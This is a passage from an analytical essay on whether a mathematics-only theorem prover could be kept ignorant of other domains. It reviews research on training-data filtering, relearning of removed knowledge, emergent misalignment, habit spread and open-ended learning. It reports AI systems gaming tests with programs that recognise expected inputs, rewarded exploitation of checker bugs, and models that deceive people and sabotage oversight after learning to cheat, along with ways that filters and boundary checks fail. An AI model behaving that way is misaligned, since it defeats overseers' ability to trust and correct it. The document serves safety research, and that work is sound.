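The dispute is partly about how long a theory's description must be. One defender of Yudkowsky guessed that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while images supply megabytes of data. Another commenter replied that the observer must also infer that a camera, a planet and apples exist, and said these are much more complicated than the laws.

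A 2022 contest on the forum LessWrong was a modest test. The organiser posted a file of 2,095 numbers produced by a short secret program and gave readers two weeks to work out the program. They reconstructed it exactly in two days. The organiser later thought the puzzle was too easy, because it used a standard way of storing numbers and the file contained every step of the process. A real message would more likely consist of a few measurements of a much larger system.

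The prover can't work out what a sender is like from a formal problem about a network, however intelligent it is. But titotal's main requirement is that an observer be able to vary conditions and isolate causes, and a system that keeps learning from users comes closer to meeting it than one that watches three frames of video. Thousands of people send the prover different problems under different circumstances, and because its replies influence what they send next, it could in effect run experiments on them.

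Language models can piece together facts that no single training example contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris, though none of those examples named it. They had learned geography beforehand, and the prover would not have. But given enough distances between cities, measured as the crow flies, the prover could still work out how the points were arranged and find that they fit a sphere better than a plane, without learning that they were cities.

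*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes how one model can pass a trait to another through data in which no reader would notice it. A model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. The preference passed between models that had started from the same base model, but generally not between others. A prover trained from scratch would therefore be fairly safe from the quirks of public chatbots, but it could pick up those of its own earlier versions if it trained on their proofs.

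### Removing a subject from the training data

Builders who cannot keep out every trace of a subject can still remove most of it and see what the system fails to learn. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a gentler version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation.

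A model could do well on a standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge without having the knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while blind guessing among the four options would score 25%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

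Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two is unwanted, and it can still miss stray passages. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to produce models that lacked medical knowledge but retained knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. They then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

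The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the filter was more effective on larger models. An ordinary model could have matched the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were dropped instead, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers to health questions were correct far less often than an ordinary model's, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

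The links between facts that Yudkowsky describes had a small effect in these results. The models filtered by token lost a little knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, and nothing measurable in other subjects. Mathematics is much further from psychology than biology is from medicine, so the prover's builders could probably remove most writing about people without making it much worse at algebra. The prover might lose some game theory and economics, which use mathematics to describe people's choices.

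The filter needs good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of them at random, even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. Builders can make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, and a large enough model will still learn the wanted subjects from what remains, but it will be somewhat worse at everything. The classifier also identifies tokens that are about medicine, which are not always the ones that make a model better at medicine. The shipping firm's route problems, for example, could pass any filter for human subjects.

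### Models trained only on old texts

Other experiments exclude all training text from after a certain date. Forecasters can use the resulting models, because a model trained on text about 2020 has information that a forecast from 2019 must exclude. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish from before 1918 and models trained on it, lists several earlier families of such models, including one with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024. A date limit should be easier to enforce than a subject limit, since in principle every document has a date.

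Filtering training data can still let through some of the knowledge it is meant to exclude. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Although a classifier was used to catch anachronisms in the documents, the model still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A smaller, earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Modern documents can be misdated, and old books can contain a later editor's introduction or footnotes. The best modern software for reading scanned pages added to the problem by sometimes inserting modern facts into old texts.

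The tools used to finish training the model also left traces in it. Levine and colleagues used examples from etiquette manuals and cookbooks to teach talkie to hold a conversation, but they had Claude judge its replies. After this training, the smaller version spoke in listicles. A simbox written by a language model would likewise risk passing that model's habits to the AI inside it.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter at this stage in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model of 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens, then taught it to follow instructions using only vocabulary from the historical documents. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff. The test can reveal leaks only about events they thought to include.

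Talkie was also less ignorant of some subjects than it looked. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language first released in 1991, and asked for new programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share, always with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. In one problem, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter forward by five, and had to write the decoder. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Its training data included the idea of undoing an operation, even though it contained no programming. Modern models trained on the web did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly as they grew.

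### Does removed knowledge come back?

In a frozen system, an excluded subject can return only if someone puts information about it in the context window. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the biology they had filtered out of the training data. The filtered models did badly on their own but well when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to understand and use text about the subject.

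Restoring the knowledge to the weights is harder. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject more than ten times as well as models that had learned it and then received safety training to suppress it. They also still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, so routine updates on harmless subjects need not undo the filter.

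A filtered model can still learn the removed subject from enough new text, though. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as one that had learned medicine and then been put through an unlearning procedure. But larger models of every kind caught up with a smaller share of their original training. Rathi and Radford also warn that much more capable models might learn a removed subject from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from a few examples in context.

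For a prover that keeps learning, these are not large amounts of text. Each cycle of Composer's training takes in billions of tokens. If a tenth of a three-billion-token cycle covered one excluded subject, that cycle would supply about as much text on it as O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole attack. The prover's users send formal statements instead of biology papers, which should slow relearning considerably. Stored memory restores excluded knowledge faster, because a note saved in one session returns to the context window in the next, and filtered models readily used information provided there.

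O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking partly solves the problem with context. This safety training scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, and models that had gone through it answered questions about the subject badly even when the context contained the answer. But the protection wore off quickly when the models trained further on harmless encyclopedia text. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model on the subject and supplied passages about it in context. A continually learning prover is routinely exposed to both if its users' inputs include the subject at all.

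So filtering the original data means the prover starts without knowledge of other domains, but it will stay that way only if its builders also filter everything it later reads, remembers or trains on. To do that, they would need a way to judge what each new piece of material could teach it. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they note that such labellers become harder to find as the models being trained grow. If the prover became the best mathematician in the world, its builders would have no stronger system to judge what a new problem might teach it.

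## Why does training in one domain change what a system does in others?

Filtering the training data limits what the prover learns about other subjects, but not what it will do when given input about them. Methods and habits it learned on mathematics may also work on other inputs, and a purely mathematical training set contains no evidence about whether they should work there.

### The cost of an extra clause

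Suppose the prover's builders penalise long proofs, as AlphaProof's did. Two rules would then fit everything the prover saw in training. The general rule is to give the shortest answer that the checker accepts. The restricted rule is to do the same if the problem is mathematics and otherwise return nothing. The two rules produce the same behaviour in mathematics, where both are harmless because the kernel accepts only valid proofs. Now suppose someone gives the prover a programming task with ten tests as the checker. A prover following the restricted rule would return nothing, but one following the general rule might return a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the task.

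Learning methods tend to settle on simpler rules among those that fit the data, which is known as simplicity bias. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by giving each rule a description length L in bits. The length can be read as a prior probability (the rule's probability before any data arrive) of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the prior. Few rules can have short descriptions, since at most 2^k rules can have a length of k bits or less.

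If the clause about mathematics costs 10 bits, the prior favours the general rule by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Once the prover has seen some data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(general | D) / P(restricted | D) = 1,024 × P(D | general) / P(D | restricted)

When D contains only mathematics, it is equally probable under both rules, so the last fraction is 1. Adding another million theorems to D would leave the odds at 1,024 to 1.

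The 10 bits are only an illustration, and the real number depends on which concepts the system already has. A model trained on a wide range of text can probably specify mathematics in a few bits, whereas the prover has been trained on nothing else and would have to construct the category from scratch. If that took 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to 1. Keeping other subjects out of the training data may therefore make the prover less likely to learn that its habits should apply only to mathematics.

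Examples from outside the domain change the odds between a general rule and one restricted to the domain. Suppose the general rule starts ahead by 1,024 to 1, and the builders add programming tasks for which the right response is to return nothing. If the examples were perfectly reliable, a single one would eliminate the general rule. Real data contain mistakes, so suppose instead that each example is four times as probable under the restricted rule. Five examples then make the odds even, and ten put the restricted rule ahead by 1,024 to 1.

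But a third rule, to return nothing if the problem is a programming task, also fits those examples. If that exception takes only 6 bits to describe, it has a 16 to 1 advantage over the restricted rule, and more programming examples won't reduce that advantage. A prover that learned this exception would still look for the shortest acceptable answer if asked to draw up a hospital rota. The builders need examples from enough subjects that a list of exceptions becomes longer than the restriction they want.

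Neural networks do not literally compare description lengths. Yang and colleagues mention that the size of a network's weights is often used as a stand-in for complexity, partly because the usual training method is biased towards simpler solutions. The bit-counting argument predicts the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to measure its strength.

### Shared features and varied tasks

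A network also uses many of the same internal features for different subjects, so adjusting them for one subject affects the others. The simplest case is a system whose output is a weighted sum of features. If a training step on input x changes the weights, the output for another input x′ changes in proportion to

φ(x) · φ(x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the values of the features. Suppose there are three features, which record whether an input has several steps, contains algebra or mentions food. A mathematics problem might have the values (1, 1, 0) and a recipe (1, 0, 1). The product of the problem with itself is 2, and its product with the recipe is 1. A training step on the problem therefore changes the output for the recipe half as much as the output for the problem, though the system never trained on a recipe.

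Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for this kind of overlap in language models with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models, which means training finished models further on a smaller set of examples, and compared the models' internal activity before and after. The activity on unrelated test questions shifted in directions moderately to highly similar to the shifts on the training questions. At the last token of each question, the shifts tended to be more similar for test questions whose activity had overlapped more with that of the training questions before fine-tuning. These correlations do not prove that the overlap caused the change in behaviour.

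Training on varied tasks also favours general methods. Suppose a method that works for only one game takes 60 bits to describe, and a general method of reasoning takes 100. If a system learns one game, the prior favours the special method by 2⁴⁰ to 1. If it learns three, the special methods take 180 bits in total, so the prior favours the general method by 2⁸⁰ to 1. The general method may then help with a fourth game. Researchers call it "learning to learn" when practice on many tasks makes new ones easier to learn.

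The prover's builders want training in one branch of mathematics to carry over to others, so they will train it on number theory, geometry and combinatorics together. But a method general enough to work in all three, such as splitting a problem into cases and checking each one, is also useful for diagnosing engine faults.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Simplicity bias can also produce a rule that is narrower than the builders wanted. Yang and colleagues give the example of a learner that sees every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long. It has to accept those made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, which are 01 and 0011. Listing them can take fewer bits than describing the pattern, so the learner may memorise the list and then reject 000111.

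A test of the same problem used small networks that evaluated nested expressions, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), and gave the last digit of the result. One network read the complete record of the calculation. The other, a recursive model, started a fresh context for each sub-calculation and could see only that part. Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. When the record was one and a half to two times the length limit used in training, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time, and the network that read the complete record was right 14.2% of the time.

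Yang and colleagues then planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer. The network with the full record scored 100% while the match held and 7% when it didn't, giving the planted number as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that number, scored 87.3%. Across six such shortcuts, the network with the full record followed the shortcut on between 70% and 99% of the new problems.

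That network could have represented the correct rule at little extra cost, as Yang and colleagues prove. The standard guarantee from learning theory does not help to select it. If the correct rule has length L and the learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.7%. This bound applies only to new problems from the training distribution, where the shortcut and the correct rule agree.

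Broad generalisation is therefore only a tendency, and the system may not generalise in the way anyone wanted. A preference for short rules can put the boundary somewhere the builders wouldn't, either by extending the prover's habits far beyond mathematics or by leaving it with a trick that works only on the kinds of theorem it has already seen.

In these experiments, hiding irrelevant information from the network made it generalise better. This restricts the network's inputs, but unlike keeping out other subjects, it requires the builders to know which information each step needs. The recursive model did worse, at 76.4%, on the longest records, where some sub-calculations were longer than any in training.

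### Skills that carry over

Training on simple games can make a language model better at mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The reward depended only on who won. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, most of them mathematical. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of a larger version rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the smaller model's score rose from 42.4% to 61.6%.

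The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. Liu and colleagues found three habits in it that appeared during play and then in the mathematics: working through cases, calculating expected values and spotting patterns. Self-play also improved the smaller model more than imitation did. Training that model on 25,000 games by a stronger player raised its average only to 39.7%.

The evidence that training on several games helps is weaker. Self-play on poker alone brought the smaller model to 43.4%, and adding the other two games raised that by about one percentage point, so most of the transfer came from learning a single game.

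Liu and colleagues also cite ViGaL, a system that Xie and colleagues trained on visual and spatial games (*Play to Generalize*, 2025). Its mathematical reasoning improved without any explicit training in mathematics. To illustrate how improving one capability can boost others, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that including code in a model's original training data makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language.

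But the gains vary widely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from the same games. The larger gains were in base models, which have had no such training, so the games may partly have taught them to use abilities they already had. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also report gains in a model already trained to reason.

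Training can also damage other skills. In self-play, the same model plays both sides of a game, and one side may have a better chance of winning. Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the reward for each side of each game and scored the model against that average. When they left this out, the models began to write empty reasoning after about 200 training steps and lost the ability to generalise. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to other examples, including fine-tuning that encouraged models to make things up and made them worse at reasoning from the context they were given. Fine-tuning on one domain also often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses skills it already had.

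This evidence makes some transfer plausible for the prover but doesn't show how much to expect. All these models had been trained on a lot of human text before they played a game, so they already had the language and general knowledge the test questions required. A prover trained only on Lean could reason very well and still be unable to read a question about chemistry. Its skill would become useful outside mathematics once someone translated the question into Lean, or once the prover learned enough to do so itself.

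### Habits that carry over

Dispositions can spread further from the domain where they were learned than skills do. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and others discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

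The reason for the insecure code seemed to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the sample code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching. The trait that spread was apparently closer to a willingness to harm the user than to a habit of writing bad code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on any of the eight sets, each with 6,000 questions, made OpenAI's GPT-4o misbehave to a similar degree. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

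So training on wrong mathematics can make a general model malicious on other subjects. The kernel keeps the prover from learning invalid proofs, but the prover can still learn bad habits in work the kernel doesn't check, such as translating a user's question into Lean.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, and it misbehaved in other domains too. A reward is a single number, which conveys much less than a full sample answer. They took this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. That fits the bit-counting argument, since a rule takes few additional bits to learn if most of it is already in the network.

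The researchers looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features that people can often interpret. Ten features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The most important, which they called the toxic persona, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training it to give bad car advice can make a villainous character more prominent. The model would then also respond as that character on unrelated subjects, such as robbing banks.

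A prover that has never read human text has learned no villainous characters for training to strengthen, so it would probably not have this form of the problem. It might still carry a simpler habit into other domains, such as looking for the shortest answer that passes a check. Builders who start from a general model, as those of the strongest mathematics systems now do, would face the full problem.

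These experiments used deliberately bad data, and the effect is less consistent in realistic conditions. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment required 25% bad advice in the health data and 75% insecure code in the coding data. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Even the most highly rated answers led to some broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated ones led to more, so bad intent in the data is evidently not the only cause.

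### How the goblins spread

A habit can also spread without training on bad answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI had trained them to adopt Nerdy, an intentionally playful personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for an answer that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for an answer to the same problem that did not.

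OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was told to be nerdy. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT, so the model had learned to respond to the instruction. But a third of the mentions came from responses without this personality, and during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instruction as in those with it.

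Later training reinforced the habit because OpenAI reused some of the models' outputs as training examples, and these outputs mentioned goblins. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

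Goblins are harmless, but a habit could spread in the prover in the same way. Suppose one group of users likes proofs by contradiction and rewards the prover for them. The prover may start using them for everyone, and if it later trains on its own proofs, the preference will grow. Checking that the proofs are valid would not reveal the change.

Training is also more likely to correct errors in a skill than unwanted habits. If the prover carries a bad method from algebra into geometry, its proofs fail and further training discourages the method. A preference for proof by contradiction, or for pleasing a particular kind of user, doesn't cause such failures, so someone has to notice the habit and decide that it is unwanted.

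### Why the narrow version is harder to learn

If misbehaviour spreads because the general rule is simpler, a model that gives bad advice in only one domain should be possible but harder to train. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this by comparing the two kinds of misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that general misalignment took a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and was a more stable solution. Since small weights are a common stand-in for simplicity, this is the closest available measurement of how much more complex the rule becomes when it is limited to one domain.

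Soligo and colleagues suppressed the spread of misalignment with a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues report that a small amount of further training without the penalty made the misalignment generalise. A prover that keeps learning would therefore need the penalty in every later update.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several patterns, hoping that some runs would fit the financial data equally well but leave other behaviour intact. They found no meaningful difference of this kind. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere. They tested only a few patterns, so a narrower solution may exist that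 their method could not reach.

### Keeping the effect narrow

Kaczér and colleagues compared several countermeasures that a company could apply during fine-tuning. A good countermeasure should stop bad behaviour from spreading while letting the model learn its narrow task, even when that task is to give bad advice. If it also blocks the bad advice, it may be blocking learning in general. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge considered misaligned, for a model with 7 billion weights fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

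| Countermeasure | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Instruction to be evil during training | 16.5 | 18.1 |
| Mixing in random ordinary examples | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Mixing in selected ordinary examples | 0.8 | 21.7 |

The penalty in the second row adds a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

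total loss = error on the training data + λ · D(new model, original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It greatly reduced the spread, but it also made some new tasks impossible to learn. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra exercise in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty scored no more than 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had seen little of, so the cost depends on how much the new task conflicts with old habits. For a prover, conflict of this kind could be routine, because mathematicians often give familiar symbols new meanings.

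The "evil" direction is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes malicious answers from helpful ones. It is added artificially during training, so the weights do not have to change to produce it, and removed afterwards. This worked very well against the spread, but the model learned much less of its narrow task. The method also failed badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but with the "evil" direction added at the strength used in the other experiments, accuracy fell to 38% instead.

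Mixing in ordinary examples had the best overall balance. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers that an aligned model found likely and several misaligned models found unlikely, then dropped the refusals because they had made the model less coherent. An extra 5% of such data reduced general misalignment by 94% on average across four domains, with little or no loss of narrow learning. But after the legal training, 15% of the model's general answers were still incoherent, compared with 23% without a countermeasure and 2% with the penalty.

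These examples serve as the out-of-domain data in the bit-counting argument. They make the general rule improbable, but do not determine which restricted rule will replace it. To test what models learn from such mixtures, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It also gave misaligned answers to a question unrelated to recipes, about how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

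The same thing happened with code. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The boundary the models had learned depended on superficial features of the training data, such as a format or a mention of the sea. Standard tests missed the problem because they contained none of those features.

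Later training on good examples also looks more effective in standard tests than it is. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 ordinary conversations and also got near-zero rates on standard questions. With the Python format, however, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, which is low but about ten times the rate without the format.

 

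Telling a model to be evil during training is a form of inoculation prompting. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the bad answers, so the model need not change its general character to produce them. Dubiński and colleagues found that related wording can bring the bad behaviour back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, the case that had seemed safe in 2025. The model behaved well on standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no effect of this kind. Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced the problem but did not remove it.

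Inspecting the network may reveal what such tests miss. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. But they already knew which feature to watch, whereas the prover's builders would first have to identify which of its features matter.

The countermeasure with the best balance works by showing a model ordinary examples from other domains. This also conflicts with the plan to keep the prover ignorant, because its builders removed such examples so that it would not learn about people. If they put some back to teach the prover to tell mathematics from other domains, they also teach it something about those domains.

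## Does open-ended learning have to leave its domain?

The models in those experiments learned from data that someone had chosen, and then their training stopped. The prover's training has no set end. If it keeps proving theorems that nobody expected, it might seem bound to eventually learn or produce something outside mathematics.

Researchers call learning open-ended when it keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI able to outdo people at a wide range of tasks must have this property. The paper defines open-endedness precisely enough to check whether it conflicts with staying in one domain.

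### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a series of results X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as the proofs that the prover publishes each day. An observer who has seen the results up to time t predicts the result at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E stands for the average over anything random in the system. The system is novel to the observer if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

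In words, if an observer stops learning at time t, then however hard a result is to predict, a harder one comes later. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so an observer who has seen more results predicts the same future result better. The system is open-ended to that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

Suppose a mathematician who stops reading the prover's proofs after ten days would predict the day 20 proof with an average loss of 5. Novelty means that the mathematician's average loss would be above 5 for some later proof, perhaps the one from day 50. Learnability means that reading until day 15 would have brought the loss for day 20 below 5.

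A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because nothing new appears once you know the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching between channels with unrelated kinds of noise, each channel is new, but the earlier ones don't help you predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

The answer also depends on who is observing the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could not learn from any of them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them new and instructive, and an alien with far better aircraft might find none of them new. A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. For example, someone reading the articles of an encyclopedia in a suitable order could keep finding them surprising and instructive until their memory is full.

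### The argument from a fixed observer

The definition suggests a general argument that no domain restriction can last:

1. An open-ended system eventually produces results that an observer who has stopped learning predicts badly.
2. A boundary check, meaning a rule or trained detector that decides whether something belongs to the domain, has stopped learning if its builders fix it at release.
3. The check will therefore fail in time.

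Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe a similar problem for safety judgements. Let h(X) be the harm that a result X would do, and M_t what the observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is then

R_t(X) = E[h(X) | M_t]

and a result is acceptable if this is no more than some threshold ε. A safety judgement expires if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

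R_t(X_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(X_t*) > ε

Anyone who approved the system because of the earlier result would have been wrong to assume that later results would be as safe. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish the safety of an open-ended system once and for all at release. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan makes the related point that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single unchanging model.

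These formulas define what it means for a judgement to expire, but they do not prove that every judgement will, since a very surprising result can be harmless. Sheth and colleagues concede this for their parallel definition of expiring alignment, which they say does not follow from novelty and learnability alone because it also needs some account of human values. Both risk estimates come from the same observer at time t, so the definition covers only later results that this observer would recognise as dangerous. It does not cover the worse case, in which a fixed check mistakes a dangerous result for a safe one.

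The first premise of the argument is also stronger than the definition. Novelty requires the loss to keep growing, but not to pass any particular level. For example, the formula

E[ℓ(t, T)] = 1 + 1/t − 1/T

satisfies both conditions. An observer who stops learning at time 10 has an average loss of 1.05 at time 20 and 1.09 at time 100, and the loss never reaches 1.1. If a check works well enough at any loss below 1.1, it will work forever, even though the system is open-ended.

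The system must also be open-ended when judged by the check itself, not just by people. Hughes and colleagues describe an oracle that knows perfect play in Go and judges each version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, by its win rate against that play. The oracle finds no version novel, though human players do.

Even if the check does get worse at predicting results, it may not need to predict them, because it only has to determine whether a result belongs to the domain. People can often do that for results they could never have foreseen.

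### Go and the prover

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, illustrates this last point. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended to human experts. As training continued, it found strong moves that professionals would have thought unlikely. People improved by studying its play, but later versions could still beat those who had learned from earlier ones. AlphaGo did this without leaving Go, where the same short set of rules determines whether a move is legal, whether the move is surprising or standard.

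AlphaGo didn't need to explore the whole game to be open-ended, either. Other researchers used an adversarial search to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can keep surprising experts in one part of its domain while leaving much of the rest unexplored, so a lack of new results doesn't mean the domain is exhausted.

For the prover, the Lean kernel serves as the rules. It doesn't check a proof by comparing it with earlier proofs, so it doesn't become less reliable as the proofs become stranger. The kernel could still contain a programming error, and rewarding a system for every accepted proof would encourage it to find one. But that error would be a software fault that people can repair, not a result of open-endedness.

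Mathematics can also provide endless novelty. No program can settle every statement of arithmetic, so the prover will always have problems left to work on.

The fixed-observer argument therefore applies only if the check has to learn from examples what belongs to the domain. Checking whether a Lean proof is valid doesn't require this, but checking whether a theorem is "only mathematics" may. The shipping firm's route problems are valid Lean statements, and no short rule separates them from a graph theorist's problems about networks. To exclude the firm's problems, the builders would have to train a detector on examples of each kind. If the prover's users and methods then changed, the detector would have to classify problems unlike any of its examples.

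The builders can define the domain as whatever Lean accepts and enforce that boundary indefinitely, but the domain will then include theorems about shipping routes, compilers and shoppers. They can instead define it as mathematics that reveals nothing about people, which is closer to what they wanted but depends on a learned check that may not keep working.

They could keep training the check, and learnability gives some reason to expect this to help, since an observer who has seen more predicts better. But it only helps while the observer can still learn from what it sees. Hughes and colleagues note that at some point in AlphaZero's training, an average Go player can no longer learn anything from its play. A prover that far ahead of its check would no longer be open-ended with respect to the check, and more examples would not improve the check.

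### Creativity and control

A tight rule may also exclude the discoveries that people wanted from an open-ended system. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, illustrate this trade-off with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency controls what they study and restricts what they tell one another. The second society would probably progress much more slowly, but the first might publish a better way of making biological weapons.

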